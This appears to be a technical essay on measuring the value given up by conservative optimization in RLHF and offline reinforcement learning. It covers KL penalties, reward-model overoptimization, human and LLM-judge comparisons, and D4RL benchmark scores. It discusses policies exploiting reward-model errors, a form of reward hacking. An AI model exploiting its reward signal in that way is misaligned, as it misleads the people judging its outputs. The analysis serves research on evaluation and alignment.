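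The same table, limited to questions where every correct response is unusual, would show how much accuracy could be lost. On the other questions, the penalty removes a choice among correct answers, and measuring the value of that choice requires a judge who can tell which of two correct answers is better.

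## Measuring the loss with fresh human judgements

Choosing between two correct proofs or two accurate summaries requires a judge, and people are the obvious choice. Measuring the value lost to conservative optimization requires new human comparisons, even though a developer who has trained a reward model already has thousands. The existing comparisons cover the old policy's outputs, while the loss depends on outputs that only a less conservative policy produces.

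*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shows how far an optimized policy can move from the policies whose outputs were used to train its reward model. The researchers trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. One of their reward models learned from about 47,000 comparisons of summaries, and the most heavily optimized policy that produced those summaries was 3.2 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. They then optimized new policies against that reward model, and one of these ended up 250 nats away. Another finished at 19 nats, and even at that distance, a typical response from the new policy is about 180 million (e^19) times as probable under it as under the starting policy. Raters who see only the starting policy's outputs will almost never see such a response.

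A measure of quality that works on old outputs can also fail on new ones. ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a human-written summary, agreed with people's choices about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the baseline models, but no more often than chance on summaries from the models trained with human feedback. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar with DPO and two related methods. A DPO model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little or no relation to the quality of its own summaries.

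### Setting up the comparison

The researcher starts with prompts that were not used in training or tuning. The cautious policy and each comparator respond to every prompt, and raters see two responses side by side, in random order, without knowing which policy wrote each one. Raters can call a tie. Several raters judge at least some of the same pairs so that the researcher can report how often they agree.

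It is best to compare the two policies directly. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, measured several policies against human-written summaries. Two of them won 40.2 and 40.8 per cent of the time, yet the second beat the first in 57.2 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. A win rate against a third party measures how often a policy wins, but not how much better or worse its outputs are, so two policies can have the same win rate and still differ in quality.

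Agreement depends heavily on what the raters are comparing. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time on the training comparisons. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient labellers on two samples from the same optimized policy, to about 85 per cent, for the most proficient labellers on the easiest pairs. A cautious policy and a slightly bolder one may well produce pairs that are hard to judge, so the agreement rate should come from those pairs rather than easier ones. The researchers also repeated one comparison, between the baseline model and human-written summaries, in most batches to check whether the labellers' standards were drifting.

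Length should be checked separately because a penalty can change it. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the models trained with human feedback wrote longer summaries than people did. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the human choices, with the ratio of the two lengths as one input, and calculated the win rate for equal lengths. The adjustment reduced the models' advantage over the human-written summaries by about five points. Whether to adjust depends on whether readers benefit from the extra length, so a study can report the win rate with and without the adjustment.

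### How many comparisons are enough

Let the cautious policy's win rate differ from 50 per cent by e. With n independent comparisons, the standard error of the measured win rate is about 0.5/√n. A test at the usual 5 per cent level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting e equal to 2.8 × 0.5/√n and solving gives

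n = 1.96/e²

The 1.96 in this formula is 1.4 squared, and it matches the test's threshold only by coincidence. Detecting a win rate of 60 per cent takes 196 comparisons, 55 per cent takes 784, and 52 per cent takes 4,900. If raters call a tie on a share t of the pairs and each tie counts as half a win, the number needed is 1.96(1 − t)/e². Ties also pull the win rate towards 50 per cent, so they don't necessarily reduce the number of comparisons needed.

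In best-of-N, two selection rules that share a pool of candidates often pick the same response, and raters can skip those prompts. If the rules agree on 60 per cent of prompts and the cautious one wins 45 per cent of the others, its overall win rate is 48 per cent, counting each agreement as half a win. By the formula with ties, detecting this difference from 50 per cent takes 1,960 prompts, but raters need to judge only the 784 where the rules disagree.

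Repeated ratings of one prompt are not independent. Four raters on each of 196 prompts give 784 ratings, but if ratings of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, those 784 provide only about as much information as 314 independent ratings.

Extra raters make each verdict more reliable, though perhaps not by enough to justify the additional ratings. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. If the researchers' choice is correct and labellers' mistakes favour neither policy, a true win rate of 55 per cent appears as 52.2 per cent with one labeller per pair and 52.7 per cent with three. Detecting it takes about 4,050 prompts with one rating each, or about 2,690 prompts with three each, nearly 8,100 ratings in total. A researcher short of raters' time would therefore do better to collect one rating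 per prompt on more prompts. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, and drew 10 to 20 per cent of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. A researcher short of suitable prompts would do better to collect several ratings on each.

### Small wins and large losses

None of this arithmetic touches the size of the differences. In the example with three answers, the cautious rule could lose most comparisons and still have the higher average value. The reverse can also happen. If the cautious policy wins 60 per cent of comparisons by 1 unit of true value and loses 40 per cent by 3 units, its average advantage is

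0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

A study that counted wins in 196 comparisons would have an 80 per cent chance of finding the cautious policy significantly better, even though that policy gives up 0.6 units per prompt. If raters could accurately record the size of each difference, about 84 comparisons would give the same chance of detecting the loss.

Stiennon and colleagues found a case in which a few large differences accounted for most of the gap between two averages. Their labellers scored two kinds of news summary on a seven-point scale. The article's first three sentences averaged 6.23, and the news site's own highlights averaged 5.54. The researchers examined 143 of the comparisons. In 20 of them the opening sentences had won by three points or more, and leaving those out would have removed about 0.5 points of the 0.7-point gap. The labellers had good reasons for the wide margins, since 13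 of the 20 highlights left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. In a win rate, each of those failures would have counted the same as a slight preference.

Rating scales can also hide a loss because they have a maximum score. On the Reddit posts, 45 per cent of the summaries from the larger model trained with human feedback scored 7 out of 7. An even better summary could not have scored higher, so a cautious rule that rejected it in favour of one of these would have appeared to lose nothing. It helps to ask raters how much better one response is than the other, because two responses that would both score 7 can still differ in quality. Raters have to judge the size of the difference rather than their confidence that one response is better, since a person can be certain about a trivial difference. The nine-point scale that Stiennon and colleagues used for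 paired comparisons recorded confidence.

### Human ratings as the penalty weakens

To see how far a reward model could be trusted, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of KL penalties and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. As optimization increased, the summaries first improved and then got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. A human-rated curve therefore measures how much quality is given up when a penalty stops optimization before the peak, and how much is preserved when it prevents optimization beyond the peak. Because labellers compared the policies only with human-written summaries and not with each other, the curve is better for locating the peak than for measuring small differences between neighbouring penalties.

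The researchers also tested best-of-N with up to 2,048 candidates. Selecting by ROUGE peaked sooner and much lower than selecting by any of three reward models. When best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labellers rated their summaries about equally, so average reward may be fairer than KL divergence for comparing caution across the two methods.

Only the strength of the penalty changed along that curve, but newer methods often change several things at once, which makes human verdicts harder to interpret. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) argues that penalizing each response for its own uncertainty is too pessimistic. A reward model's last step multiplies a response's internal features by a set of weights, and the preference data leave those weights uncertain. A per-response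 penalty in effect assumes the worst plausible weights for each response separately. The paper's alternative, adversarial policy optimization, looks for the single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy as a whole.

A small example shows why this is milder. Two responses, A and B, both score 5, and one uncertain weight could either add 1 to A and subtract 1 from B or do the reverse. Per-response penalties lower both scores to 4. But no value of the weight lowers the average of the two original scores, so a policy that gives each response half the time keeps its score of 5. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is less conservative in general. The method also subtracts the score of acceptable reference responses under the same weights, which cancels any uncertainty that the policy and the references share.

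For the final comparison they combined GPT-4's verdicts with human labelling, because GPT-4 alone showed a bias towards responses in a particular position. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, on the Anthropic HH dialogue prompts and on Reddit summaries:

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty over no uncertainty penalty | 6.5 | 20 |
| Adversarial method over per-response penalty | 11.5 | 37 |
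| Adversarial method over no uncertainty penalty | 11 | 57 |
| Adversarial method over reference responses without a penalty | 10.5 | 16 |
| Adversarial method over the same method without reference responses | 6 | 57 |

The per-response penalty beat no penalty, so caution helped. The adversarial method beat the per-response penalty, as it should if that penalty was too pessimistic. But the adversarial method also had the reference responses, which seem to account for most of its lead on summaries. Giving them to the unpenalized method cut its deficit against the adversarial method from 57 points to 16, and removing them from the adversarial method left it 57 points behind the full version. The table doesn't compare the adversarial method without reference responses to the per-response penalty, a comparison that would isolate the effect of pessimism.

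The margins are also less certain than they look. All the percentages for summaries are whole numbers, which is consistent with 100 comparisons per row. With that many comparisons, the 16-point margin would have a standard error of nearly 10 points.

### Language models in place of people

Rafailov and colleagues' experiment shows why researchers so often replace human judges. They trained policies using every combination of three methods, three model sizes and seven penalty strengths, and evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and the final policy from each run, for a total of 315 policies. With 784 comparisons per policy, people would have had to make about 247,000 judgements, almost four times as many as in Stiennon and colleagues' entire dataset, which took thousands of hours to label.

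Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, rather than people, to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. They used the resulting win rates where Gao and colleagues had used the scores of a gold reward model. The win rates rose and then fell as the penalty weakened. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described this pattern well, but a simple quadratic in √KL did about as well. When the largest model was trained with a method called IPO, the win rates fell little or not at all. In that case, as judged by GPT-4, a tighter penalty could prevent almost no loss and could mainly give up value.

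Whether a remedy seems to work can depend on how the researcher accounts for the judge's preference for longer responses. A version of DPO with a length penalty had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO after correction for length, but it did worse in part of the KL range.

Xu and colleagues' experiment also relied on a language model. They say that KL regularization excludes good policies, and the judge behind that claim was Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a reward model to lower the scores of the responses that best-of-64 would select, while still predicting the human preferences in its training data. They then ran reinforcement learning on both the ordinary and the pessimistic reward model, with a KL penalty and without one. The percentages of comparisons won against human-written summaries were:

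| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |

The KL penalty saved 33 points with the ordinary reward model but lost 4.8 with the pessimistic one, which was already somewhat cautious. The main evidence for the claim is the policy at 114 nats. Any tight limit on KL divergence would have ruled it out, yet its summaries did at least as well with the judge as those of any other policy in the table.

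The 4.8-point loss could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used, but nearly all their win rates on summaries are multiples of 0.2, which would be consistent with 500 prompts. With that many, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the two sets of verdicts were independent. They also list only one strength for the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty might have lost less. The head-to-head result is less likely to be due to chance. The unpenalized policy trained on the pessimistic reward model won 57.2 per cent of comparisons with the penalized policy trained on the ordinary one, which would be more than three standard errors above 50 per cent with 500 prompts. About 380 human comparisons would probably be enough to confirm a preference of that size, if human judges share it.

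The best-of-N results were less conclusive. The pessimistic reward model was ahead by 9.8 points with 16 candidates but by only 2.6 with 128. The ordinary model's selections generally improved over that range, so a larger pool might have erased the difference.

A small sample of human judgements can correct a win rate estimated by a language model. If the language model gives the cautious policy a 56 per cent win rate on 5,000 prompts, and on 500 of those prompts it gives 57 per cent and people give 52 per cent, the corrected figure is 56 − 5, or 51 per cent. The correction is useful only if the language model and people agree often enough. For close contests, its standard error is roughly √(d/500), where d is the share of the 500 prompts on which they disagree. This is 2.2 points at 25 per cent disagreement, the same as for the 500 human judgements alone, and 1.4 points at 10 per cent. People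 must judge outputs from the policies under test, because agreement on an older policy's outputs may not carry over.

### A check on thirty prompts

The same dispute about caution exists for image generators. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that preference training reduces quality by pushing these models away from the range of images they learned to produce. Their method, ThermoDPO, adds an anchor that pulls the model towards the preferred images in the training pairs. They concede that leaving the original range can help when the starting model is weak.

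Their toy experiment could not have detected such a benefit. A model generates points near a curved surface. Half of the final score rewards staying on the surface, and the other half rewards points that are both preferred and on the surface. FlowDPO, an unanchored method, put 92 per cent of its points in the preferred region but scored zero because none of them lay on the surface. This scoring assumes that an unfamiliar output is worthless, and a human comparison should test that assumption.

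Han and colleagues ran a human comparison on real images, using models trained to render written text correctly. When software read the text in the images, the anchored method scored 0.87 and FlowDPO with a KL penalty scored 0.92, so the anchored method lost some text accuracy by this measure. It scored higher on an automatic measure of general image quality, 9.46 to 8.58. In paired comparisons on 30 prompts, people generally preferred its images for visual quality, and the researchers describe it as competitive on text accuracy.

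Thirty prompts are enough to support a claim of a large difference. A method that won 25 of 30 comparisons would almost certainly be better on prompts of that kind, since chance would produce such a result less than once in a thousand trials. A finding that a method is "competitive" is much weaker. Without ties, a method has to win at least 21 of 30 comparisons to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. If a less anchored method were better at text on 60 per cent of prompts, the study would have only about an 18 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The human check therefore can't rule out the loss that the software measured.

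Rare losses are harder still to catch. If caution suppressed an outstanding image on one prompt in twenty, a sample of 30 prompts would contain 1.5 such cases on average, and none about 21 per cent of the time. Adding raters would not help, because they would be looking at the same 30 prompts.

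## Measuring regret in offline reinforcement-learning benchmarks

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed log of situations, actions and rewards. Researchers then test the policy in a simulator, whose reward serves as the gold standard. They can run the policy thousands of times and record the reward of every run, so they can detect losses that a human comparison on thirty prompts would miss. Offline reinforcement learning is meant for fields such as medicine and driving, where trial and error is dangerous, but most of its benchmarks use simulated robots.

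The usual measure of loss in this field is regret, also called suboptimality:

regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

J is a policy's expected return, or expected total reward in an episode, and π* is the optimal policy, which has the highest expected return. Regret is therefore the value forgone relative to the optimal policy. It can't be negative, and like the shortfall from an oracle, it combines avoidable loss with an information gap.

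### Why the log must cover the best path

Jin and colleagues analyse a cautious method called pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of an episode. Each step involves four operations:

1. Estimate every action's value from the log, as its immediate reward plus the value already calculated for the situation it leads to.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ, which is large where the log has few relevant trials.
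3. Raise negative results to zero, and cap the rest at the most reward the remaining steps could yield.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, and pass that lowered value back to the step before.

Suppose each action's penalty Γ is at least as large as the error in its estimated value. In a one-step problem, an action's lowered value then never exceeds its true value and falls short of it by at most 2Γ, with up to Γ from the estimation error and Γ from the penalty. The chosen action has the highest lowered value, so its true value is at least the best action's lowered value. The chosen action's true value is therefore at most 2Γ below the best action's, where Γ is the best action's penalty. The other actions' penalties don't affect this bound.

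Over a whole episode, the same argument gives the bound on regret described earlier, which is twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. The log can come from a policy that behaves very differently from the optimal one, as long as it contains enough trials of the optimal policy's actions. If the log covers that path well, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as much data halves it.

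The guarantee still leaves room for avoidable loss. Suppose that action A is worth 0.5 and has 10,000 trials in the log, while B is worth 0.8 and has 100. Each trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error is 0.01 for A's average and 0.1 for B's. A second log also contains a single trial of each of 100 worthless actions. If a rule subtracts a fixed number of standard errors from each average and picks the highest result, its expected reward is:

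| Standard errors subtracted | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Subtracting four standard errors has a more than 99 per cent chance of covering every estimation error in the second log. Of the three penalties, it is the best for that log and the worst for the first, yet its regret is 0.22 on both, and all of that regret is avoidable. A rule that ignored actions with fewer than 50 trials and chose the highest average among the rest would earn 0.80 from either log, although it would miss the best action in a log where that action had only 20 trials.

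The penalties needed for a formal guarantee can be far too large to use. For problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d features, Jin and colleagues set the penalty's scale at

β = c · d · H · √log(2dHK/ξ)

H is the number of steps in an episode, K is the number of episodes in the log, ξ is the permitted probability of failure, and c is an unspecified constant. In the simplest case, where each feature marks one combination of situation and action, an action tried n times has a penalty of β/√(n + 1). With 100 features, 100 steps, 10,000 episodes, a failure probability of 0.05 and c = 1, even an action that appears at the same step of every episode gets a penalty of about 470, although a whole episode can't be worth more than 100. Every lowered value therefore becomes zero, so the values no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones. Practical methods use much smaller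 penalties, and someone has to choose their size.

### How conservative Q-learning lowers its estimates

The best-known practical method comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It modifies Q-learning, which estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

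r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the logged reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would take there. If the log contains no trial of a′ in that situation, Q(s′, a′) is a guess. The policy favours actions with high guesses, so the errors it picks up are mostly overestimates, and training carries them back to earlier steps. An agent that could act would try a′ and discover the mistake.

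Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

α · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions)

This lowers the estimates for actions that the policy prefers and raises them for actions in the log. In a one-step problem with a separate estimate for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = estimated reward of a − α · (π(a)/π_log(a) − 1)

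where π_log(a) is the action's share of the log. Suppose that α is 0.1 and the policy takes an action half of the time. If the action makes up 1 per cent of the log, its estimate falls by 4.9. If it makes up 80 per cent, its estimate rises by about 0.04.

The reduction, averaged over the policy's own actions, is α times the χ² divergence between the policy and the log. Huang and colleagues limit the same divergence in best-of-N. Kumar and colleagues prove that their method in effect maximizes the return estimated from the log, minus α/(1 − γ) times this divergence.

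In a two-action example, raising the penalty weight α increases regret if the logged rewards are accurate but reduces it if they make a bad action look good. The log takes action A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and its rewards give estimated values of 0 for A and 1 for B. Maximizing the penalized return gives B a probability of 0.1 + 0.045/α, up to a limit of 1. The policy therefore takes B 100 per cent of the time at α = 0.05, 55 per cent at α = 0.1 and 19 per cent at α = 0.5. If the estimates are correct, regret at these settings is 0, 0.45 and 0.81. If B is really worth −1 and its logged rewards were high by chance, regret is 1, 0.55 and 0.19.

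In this formula the penalty depends on an action's share of the log, not on its number of trials. An action that makes up 1 per cent of a million logged steps has 10,000 trials, enough to estimate its value well, yet it gets the same penalty as an action tried once in a log of 100 steps. Pessimistic value iteration would penalize it only a tenth to a hundredth as much, because that penalty shrinks as trials accumulate. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for a guarantee falls as the log grows, so a developer who keeps α fixed will give up more and more avoidable value.

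A method can underestimate a policy's value without losing return. On three logs from a simulated one-legged robot, Kumar and colleagues compared each method's predicted value for its own policy with the return the policy earned. Conservative Q-learning's predictions were 7 to 43 too low. Those of a stricter version, without the term that raises the values of logged actions, were 23 to 157 too low. Taking the minimum of 20 Q-functions, which should be cautious, gave predictions about 2,500 to 885,000 too high. These gaps don't measure regret, which can be found only by running the policies. A method that underestimates every action by 43 still ranks the actions correctly and loses nothing, but an error of 1 on a single action can change which one it chooses.

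### A score of 100 is not the optimum

Most such runs use D4RL, a collection of logs with matching simulators. It converts a policy's return into a normalized score:

score = 100 · (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list the reference returns for its three walking and running robots:

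| Robot | Random policy | Expert | Return per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −280.18 | 12,135.0 | 124.2 |
| Hopper | −20.27 | 3,234.3 | 32.5 |
| Walker2d | 1.63 | 4,592.3 | 45.9 |

A Hopper policy with a return of 3,000 therefore scores

100 · (3,000 + 20.27) / (3,234.3 + 20.27) = 92.8

In the other direction, a Hopper score of 58.0 corresponds to a return of −20.27 + 0.58 · 3,254.57, or about 1,867.

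The "expert" is an agent trained in the simulator by soft actor-critic, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm. Nobody has shown that it is optimal, and some policies beat it. The method of Lyu and colleagues scored 114.2 on one Walker2d log, a return of about 5,244, so the optimal return is at least that high, apart from measurement noise. On another Walker2d log, the same method scored 107.2. Its regret there is at least 7 points, even though it beat the expert by 7.2. The two policies learned from different data, but their scores can still be compared because the optimal return depends only on the simulator.

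The shortfall from 100 therefore understates regret by an unknown amount, and published scores allow only a rough estimate. Kumar and colleagues report a score of 153.9 for conservative Q-learning on expert Walker2d data, a return of about 7,067. When Lyu and colleagues ran the method on a newer release of the data, it scored 108.5. If the first figure is right, the policy that scored 107.2 has a regret of at least 46.7 points.

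Value forgone against another policy avoids this problem, because it doesn't require the optimal return.

### Milder penalties on the same robots

Lyu and colleagues argue that existing methods are too pessimistic. Their idealized rule gives any action missing from the log a value just below that of the best logged action in the same situation, which is low enough to keep it from being chosen over that action. Conservative Q-learning can push the value much lower, and because a neural network's estimates for similar actions move together, this can also distort the estimates for good logged actions. The practical version of Lyu and colleagues' rule trains a second network to imitate the logged actions, draws ten actions from it, and uses the highest of their Q-values as the target for whatever action the policy proposes.

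They tested the method on five kinds of log for each robot. A random log comes from an untrained policy, a medium log from a partly trained one, and an expert log from the expert. A medium-replay log contains everything the medium agent experienced during training, and a medium-expert log combines medium and expert data. The average scores over the three robots were:

| Log | Imitation | No caution | Conservative Q-learning | Mildly conservative |
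|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 13.5 | 10.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 56.1 | 18.6 | 57.8 | 77.9 |
| Medium-replay | 24.8 | 2.6 | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| Medium-expert | 62.7 | 10.3 | 96.4 | 104.3 |
| Expert | 102.1 | 0.2 | 100.4 | 104.9 |

The "no caution" column shows scores for soft actor-critic trained on the log without a penalty. Conservative Q-learning scored 3.3 points lower than this on random logs and between 39 and 100 points higher on the others. The loss on random logs comes mostly from HalfCheetah, where the unpenalized method scored 29.7 and conservative Q-learning scored 17.5. Random actions cover a wide range of possibilities, though with few examples of each, so caution may be less useful there.

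Conservative Q-learning scored lower than the milder method on every kind of log, by 11.9 points on average. Both methods learned from the same data, so the gap measures avoidable loss. The size of that loss is uncertain because each score averages only four training runs. On the medium Hopper log, conservative Q-learning scored 53.0, with a standard deviation of 28.5 between runs. The milder method's 25.4-point lead on that log is less than two standard errors.

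Much of the loss seems to come from penalizing the wrong actions. PBRL trains several Q-functions and penalizes actions on which they disagree. In the results Lyu and colleagues list, it averaged 74.4 over the 15 logs, compared with 67.3 for conservative Q-learning and 79.2 for the milder method. Its more selective penalty recovered 7.1 of the 11.9 points separating the other two. The milder method also has avoidable losses. On the medium-replay log for HalfCheetah it scored 56.8, while MOPO, which learns a model of the robot's movements from the log and penalizes uncertain predictions, scored 69.2.

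These gains provide little evidence about whether the method can find good actions that are missing from the log. In its idealized form, the mildly conservative rule never chooses such actions, however good they are. A 2024 correction to the rule's definition does not change this, and the researchers say it barely affects the theory and leaves the practical algorithm unchanged. Any value the method recovers must come from using logged actions better or from the network following the rule imperfectly.

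An earlier attempt gave a smaller and less stable estimate of the loss. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the term that raises logged actions by 1 + δ, so that estimates would stay closer to the true values. They compared their scores with those that Kumar and colleagues had published:

| Log | Conservative Q-learning, 2020 | Less conservative version, 2021 | Conservative Q-learning, newer data, 2022 |
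|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.7 | 17.7 | 10.2 |
| Medium | 60.5 | 75.7 | 57.8 |
| Medium-replay | 40.5 | 54.3 | 72.0 |
| Medium-expert | 90.7 | 92.2 | 96.4 |
| Expert | 122.9 | 107.5 | 100.4 |

The less conservative version gained about 14 or 15 points on medium and medium-replay logs and lost 15 on expert logs, for an average gain of 3.0. The loss on expert logs comes entirely from the doubtful score of 153.9. The gain on medium-replay logs looks doubtful too, because conservative Q-learning's average on those logs rose by 31.5 points when Lyu and colleagues ran it on the newer release. That rise is more than twice the gain Zhang and colleagues had measured. Comparing the two methods on the newer logs would show how much of that gain remains.

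Even a reliable gain would be hard to attribute to reduced caution. In the one-step formula, the factor 1 + δ adds the same amount, αδ, to the estimate for every logged action. The estimates become less pessimistic, but their order stays the same, so the policy does too. Any effect must come from the network's approximations or from problems with many steps. For example, a bonus at every step favours long episodes, and the largest gains were in the Hopper and Walker2d tasks, where an episode ends when the robot falls. Zhang and colleagues also changed how often training used rare data, which may explain part of the improvement.

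Their work on rare data provides better evidence of avoidable loss. They mixed random and expert data in different proportions and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share rose from 50 to 90 per cent. But a log of a million steps with 90 per cent random data contains about 100,000 expert steps. A simple clustering algorithm, given only the logged situations, actions and rewards, put more than 95 per cent of HalfCheetah's expert steps in a group with no random steps. For Walker2d, the corresponding group held 95,634 expert steps and 110 random ones. Each log therefore contained enough information to find the expert's behaviour, and a policy that imitated the expert group would probably have scored well. A penalty that depends on an action's share of the log, as in the one-step formula, would produce this kind of failure.

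### Choosing the penalty in the simulator

Benchmark researchers, unlike a developer with only a log, can run several policies and keep the best, which affects the measured loss. Lyu and colleagues' method has a weight λ that balances ordinary training against the special treatment of unfamiliar actions. They searched seven values from 0.3 to 0.95 and used different values for different logs. They call the need to tune λ a drawback and leave automatic tuning to future work, which suggests they relied on returns from the simulator to choose λ.

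Luck accounts for part of the benefit of such a search. If all seven settings were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 2 points, the top-scoring one would look 2.7 points better than it was. Real differences between settings probably matter more. On the medium-replay Hopper log, value estimates collapsed at λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, but the researchers chose 0.3 for expert Walker2d data. They recommend values of at least 0.7, yet five of their 15 choices were lower, so a developer who followed the recommendation would not have obtained all of the published scores.

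Lyu and colleagues ran conservative Q-learning from its official code and describe no comparable search for its best settings. If they tuned only the milder method, the 11.9-point difference combines the loss from excessive caution with the benefit of access to the simulator. The simulator provides information that the log does not, so the part of the difference due to that access isn't avoidable loss. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of trial runs on some robots, then fix the settings and report scores on other robots.

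Zhang and colleagues' results show that performance can depend heavily on δ. When δ was too large, value estimates grew without limit and the return fell to almost zero. When δ was too small, the method was very conservative and performed poorly. A developer could notice the first failure from the value estimates alone, but the second would look like ordinary caution.

### When imitation already scores well

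On expert logs, plain imitation averaged 102.1 and conservative Q-learning 100.4. It is hard to measure the loss from excessive caution on such data, because even a policy that only copies the log matches the expert. Better policies may exist, but a narrow log contains little evidence about them. Averaging expert logs with the others therefore shrinks the measured loss. Excluding the expert logs raises conservative Q-learning's shortfall from the milder method from 11.9 to 13.7 points.

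Imitation, the simplest way to use the data, also does well on some harder tasks. Kumar and colleagues tested two versions of conservative Q-learning on a simulated hand with 24 joints, using data from human demonstrations and from policies that imitate them. In one pen-handling task, imitation scored 56.9 and the two versions scored 39.2 and 40.3, a loss of about 17 points, although Kumar and colleagues write that versions of their method were the only ones to improve on imitation.

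Mazes are more revealing because reaching the goal can require joining parts of several mediocre attempts. On four maze logs, imitation averaged −2.0, conservative Q-learning 19.6 and the mildly conservative method 102.2. This is the largest gap Lyu and colleagues report, but they took the scores for imitation and conservative Q-learning from another paper and tuned their own method for each maze.

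### Good scores from wrong rewards

A pessimistic method can also score well without learning anything from the rewards. If a researcher replaces every reward in an expert log with zero, only the penalty distinguishes one policy from another in the idealized version of conservative Q-learning. The policy that produced the log has the lowest penalty, so the method becomes imitation, which averaged 102.1 on expert data.

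Reversed rewards may do surprisingly little harm. Suppose that, in the example with two actions, A makes up 90 per cent of the log and is worth 1, while B is worth 0. At α = 0.5, the policy chooses A 99 per cent of the time with correct rewards. If the researcher swaps the rewards, so that B appears better, the policy still chooses A 81 per cent of the time. A policy that imitates the log chooses A 90 per cent of the time, so most of the score comes from the quality of the log.

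The effect is stronger for some robots. If a log contains mostly long episodes in which Hopper stays upright, the penalty for departing from the log also indirectly discourages falling. A policy that stays close to the log will then tend to stay upright and collect reward for longer than one that tries other actions and falls.

A high score on such a log is therefore weak evidence that a cautious method has kept the value available in the reward. Training the same method on correct, zero and reversed rewards would separate the reward's contribution from that of the log and the penalty. If the three scores are nearly equal, they come mostly from the log and the penalty, and the benchmark is of little use for measuring the value lost through caution. If the score falls sharply without correct rewards, the method is using them, and comparing penalty strengths becomes informative. The same pattern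 could appear in language models, where a heavy KL penalty towards a good reference policy would make even a useless reward model look harmless.

### The least caution that a reliability target allows

A developer without a simulator could decide how cautious to be by setting a limit on how often estimates are too high. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive the least conservative way to meet such a limit. Some caution is unavoidable in their setting because the highest of many unbiased estimates tends to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

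Li and colleagues consider problems with a finite number of situations and actions, and judge a policy by its long-run average reward. The log is a single unbroken sequence of T steps from a policy that may be unknown. They require the probability of overestimating a policy's reward to shrink at least as fast as e^(−ρT), where a larger ρ is stricter. Their estimate is the policy's lowest average reward under any model of the environment within a distance ρ of the logged data, where distance is a form of relative entropy. They prove that, as the log grows, no other estimator that meets the requirement gives higher estimates.

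A simplified case with independent steps shows the idea. Suppose that a policy earned a reward of 1 on 60 per cent of the logged steps and nothing on the rest. The relative entropy between a 60 per cent rate and a true rate q is

0.6 · log(0.6/q) + 0.4 · log(0.4/(1 − q))

With ρ = 0.02, the lowest rate within the limit is about 0.50, so the method returns 0.50. An estimator that always returned 0.40 here would be more conservative than the target requires.

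The result concerns predicted reward, and higher predictions do not always lead to better policies. An estimator can become less pessimistic about every policy and still rank them in the same order, as with the constant that Zhang and colleagues add. Li and colleagues also show that their estimator gives an efficient estimate of the best achievable reward, which limits how much a developer would underestimate the reward that the log can support. The exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in general, and the running time of their approximation grows exponentially with the number of situations and actions. They report competitive results on standard test problems, but the method does not apply directly to the D4RL robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

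## How errors in the gold standard distort the measured loss

In a benchmark simulator, the reward that grades a policy is the true reward by definition. Large reward models, language-model judges and human raters only estimate true value, and their mistakes carry over into the measured loss. Write the gold score of a response as its true value plus a gold error. Averaging over each policy's responses and subtracting gives

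measured value forgone = true value forgone + (comparator's average gold error − conservative policy's average gold error)

If the gold standard scores every response two points too high, the error cancels when one policy's average score is subtracted from the other's, and the measured loss is correct. The measured loss is wrong if the gold standard's average error differs between the two policies. Such a difference is likely because the conservative policy produces familiar responses, while the comparator produces more unfamiliar ones, some excellent and some bad.

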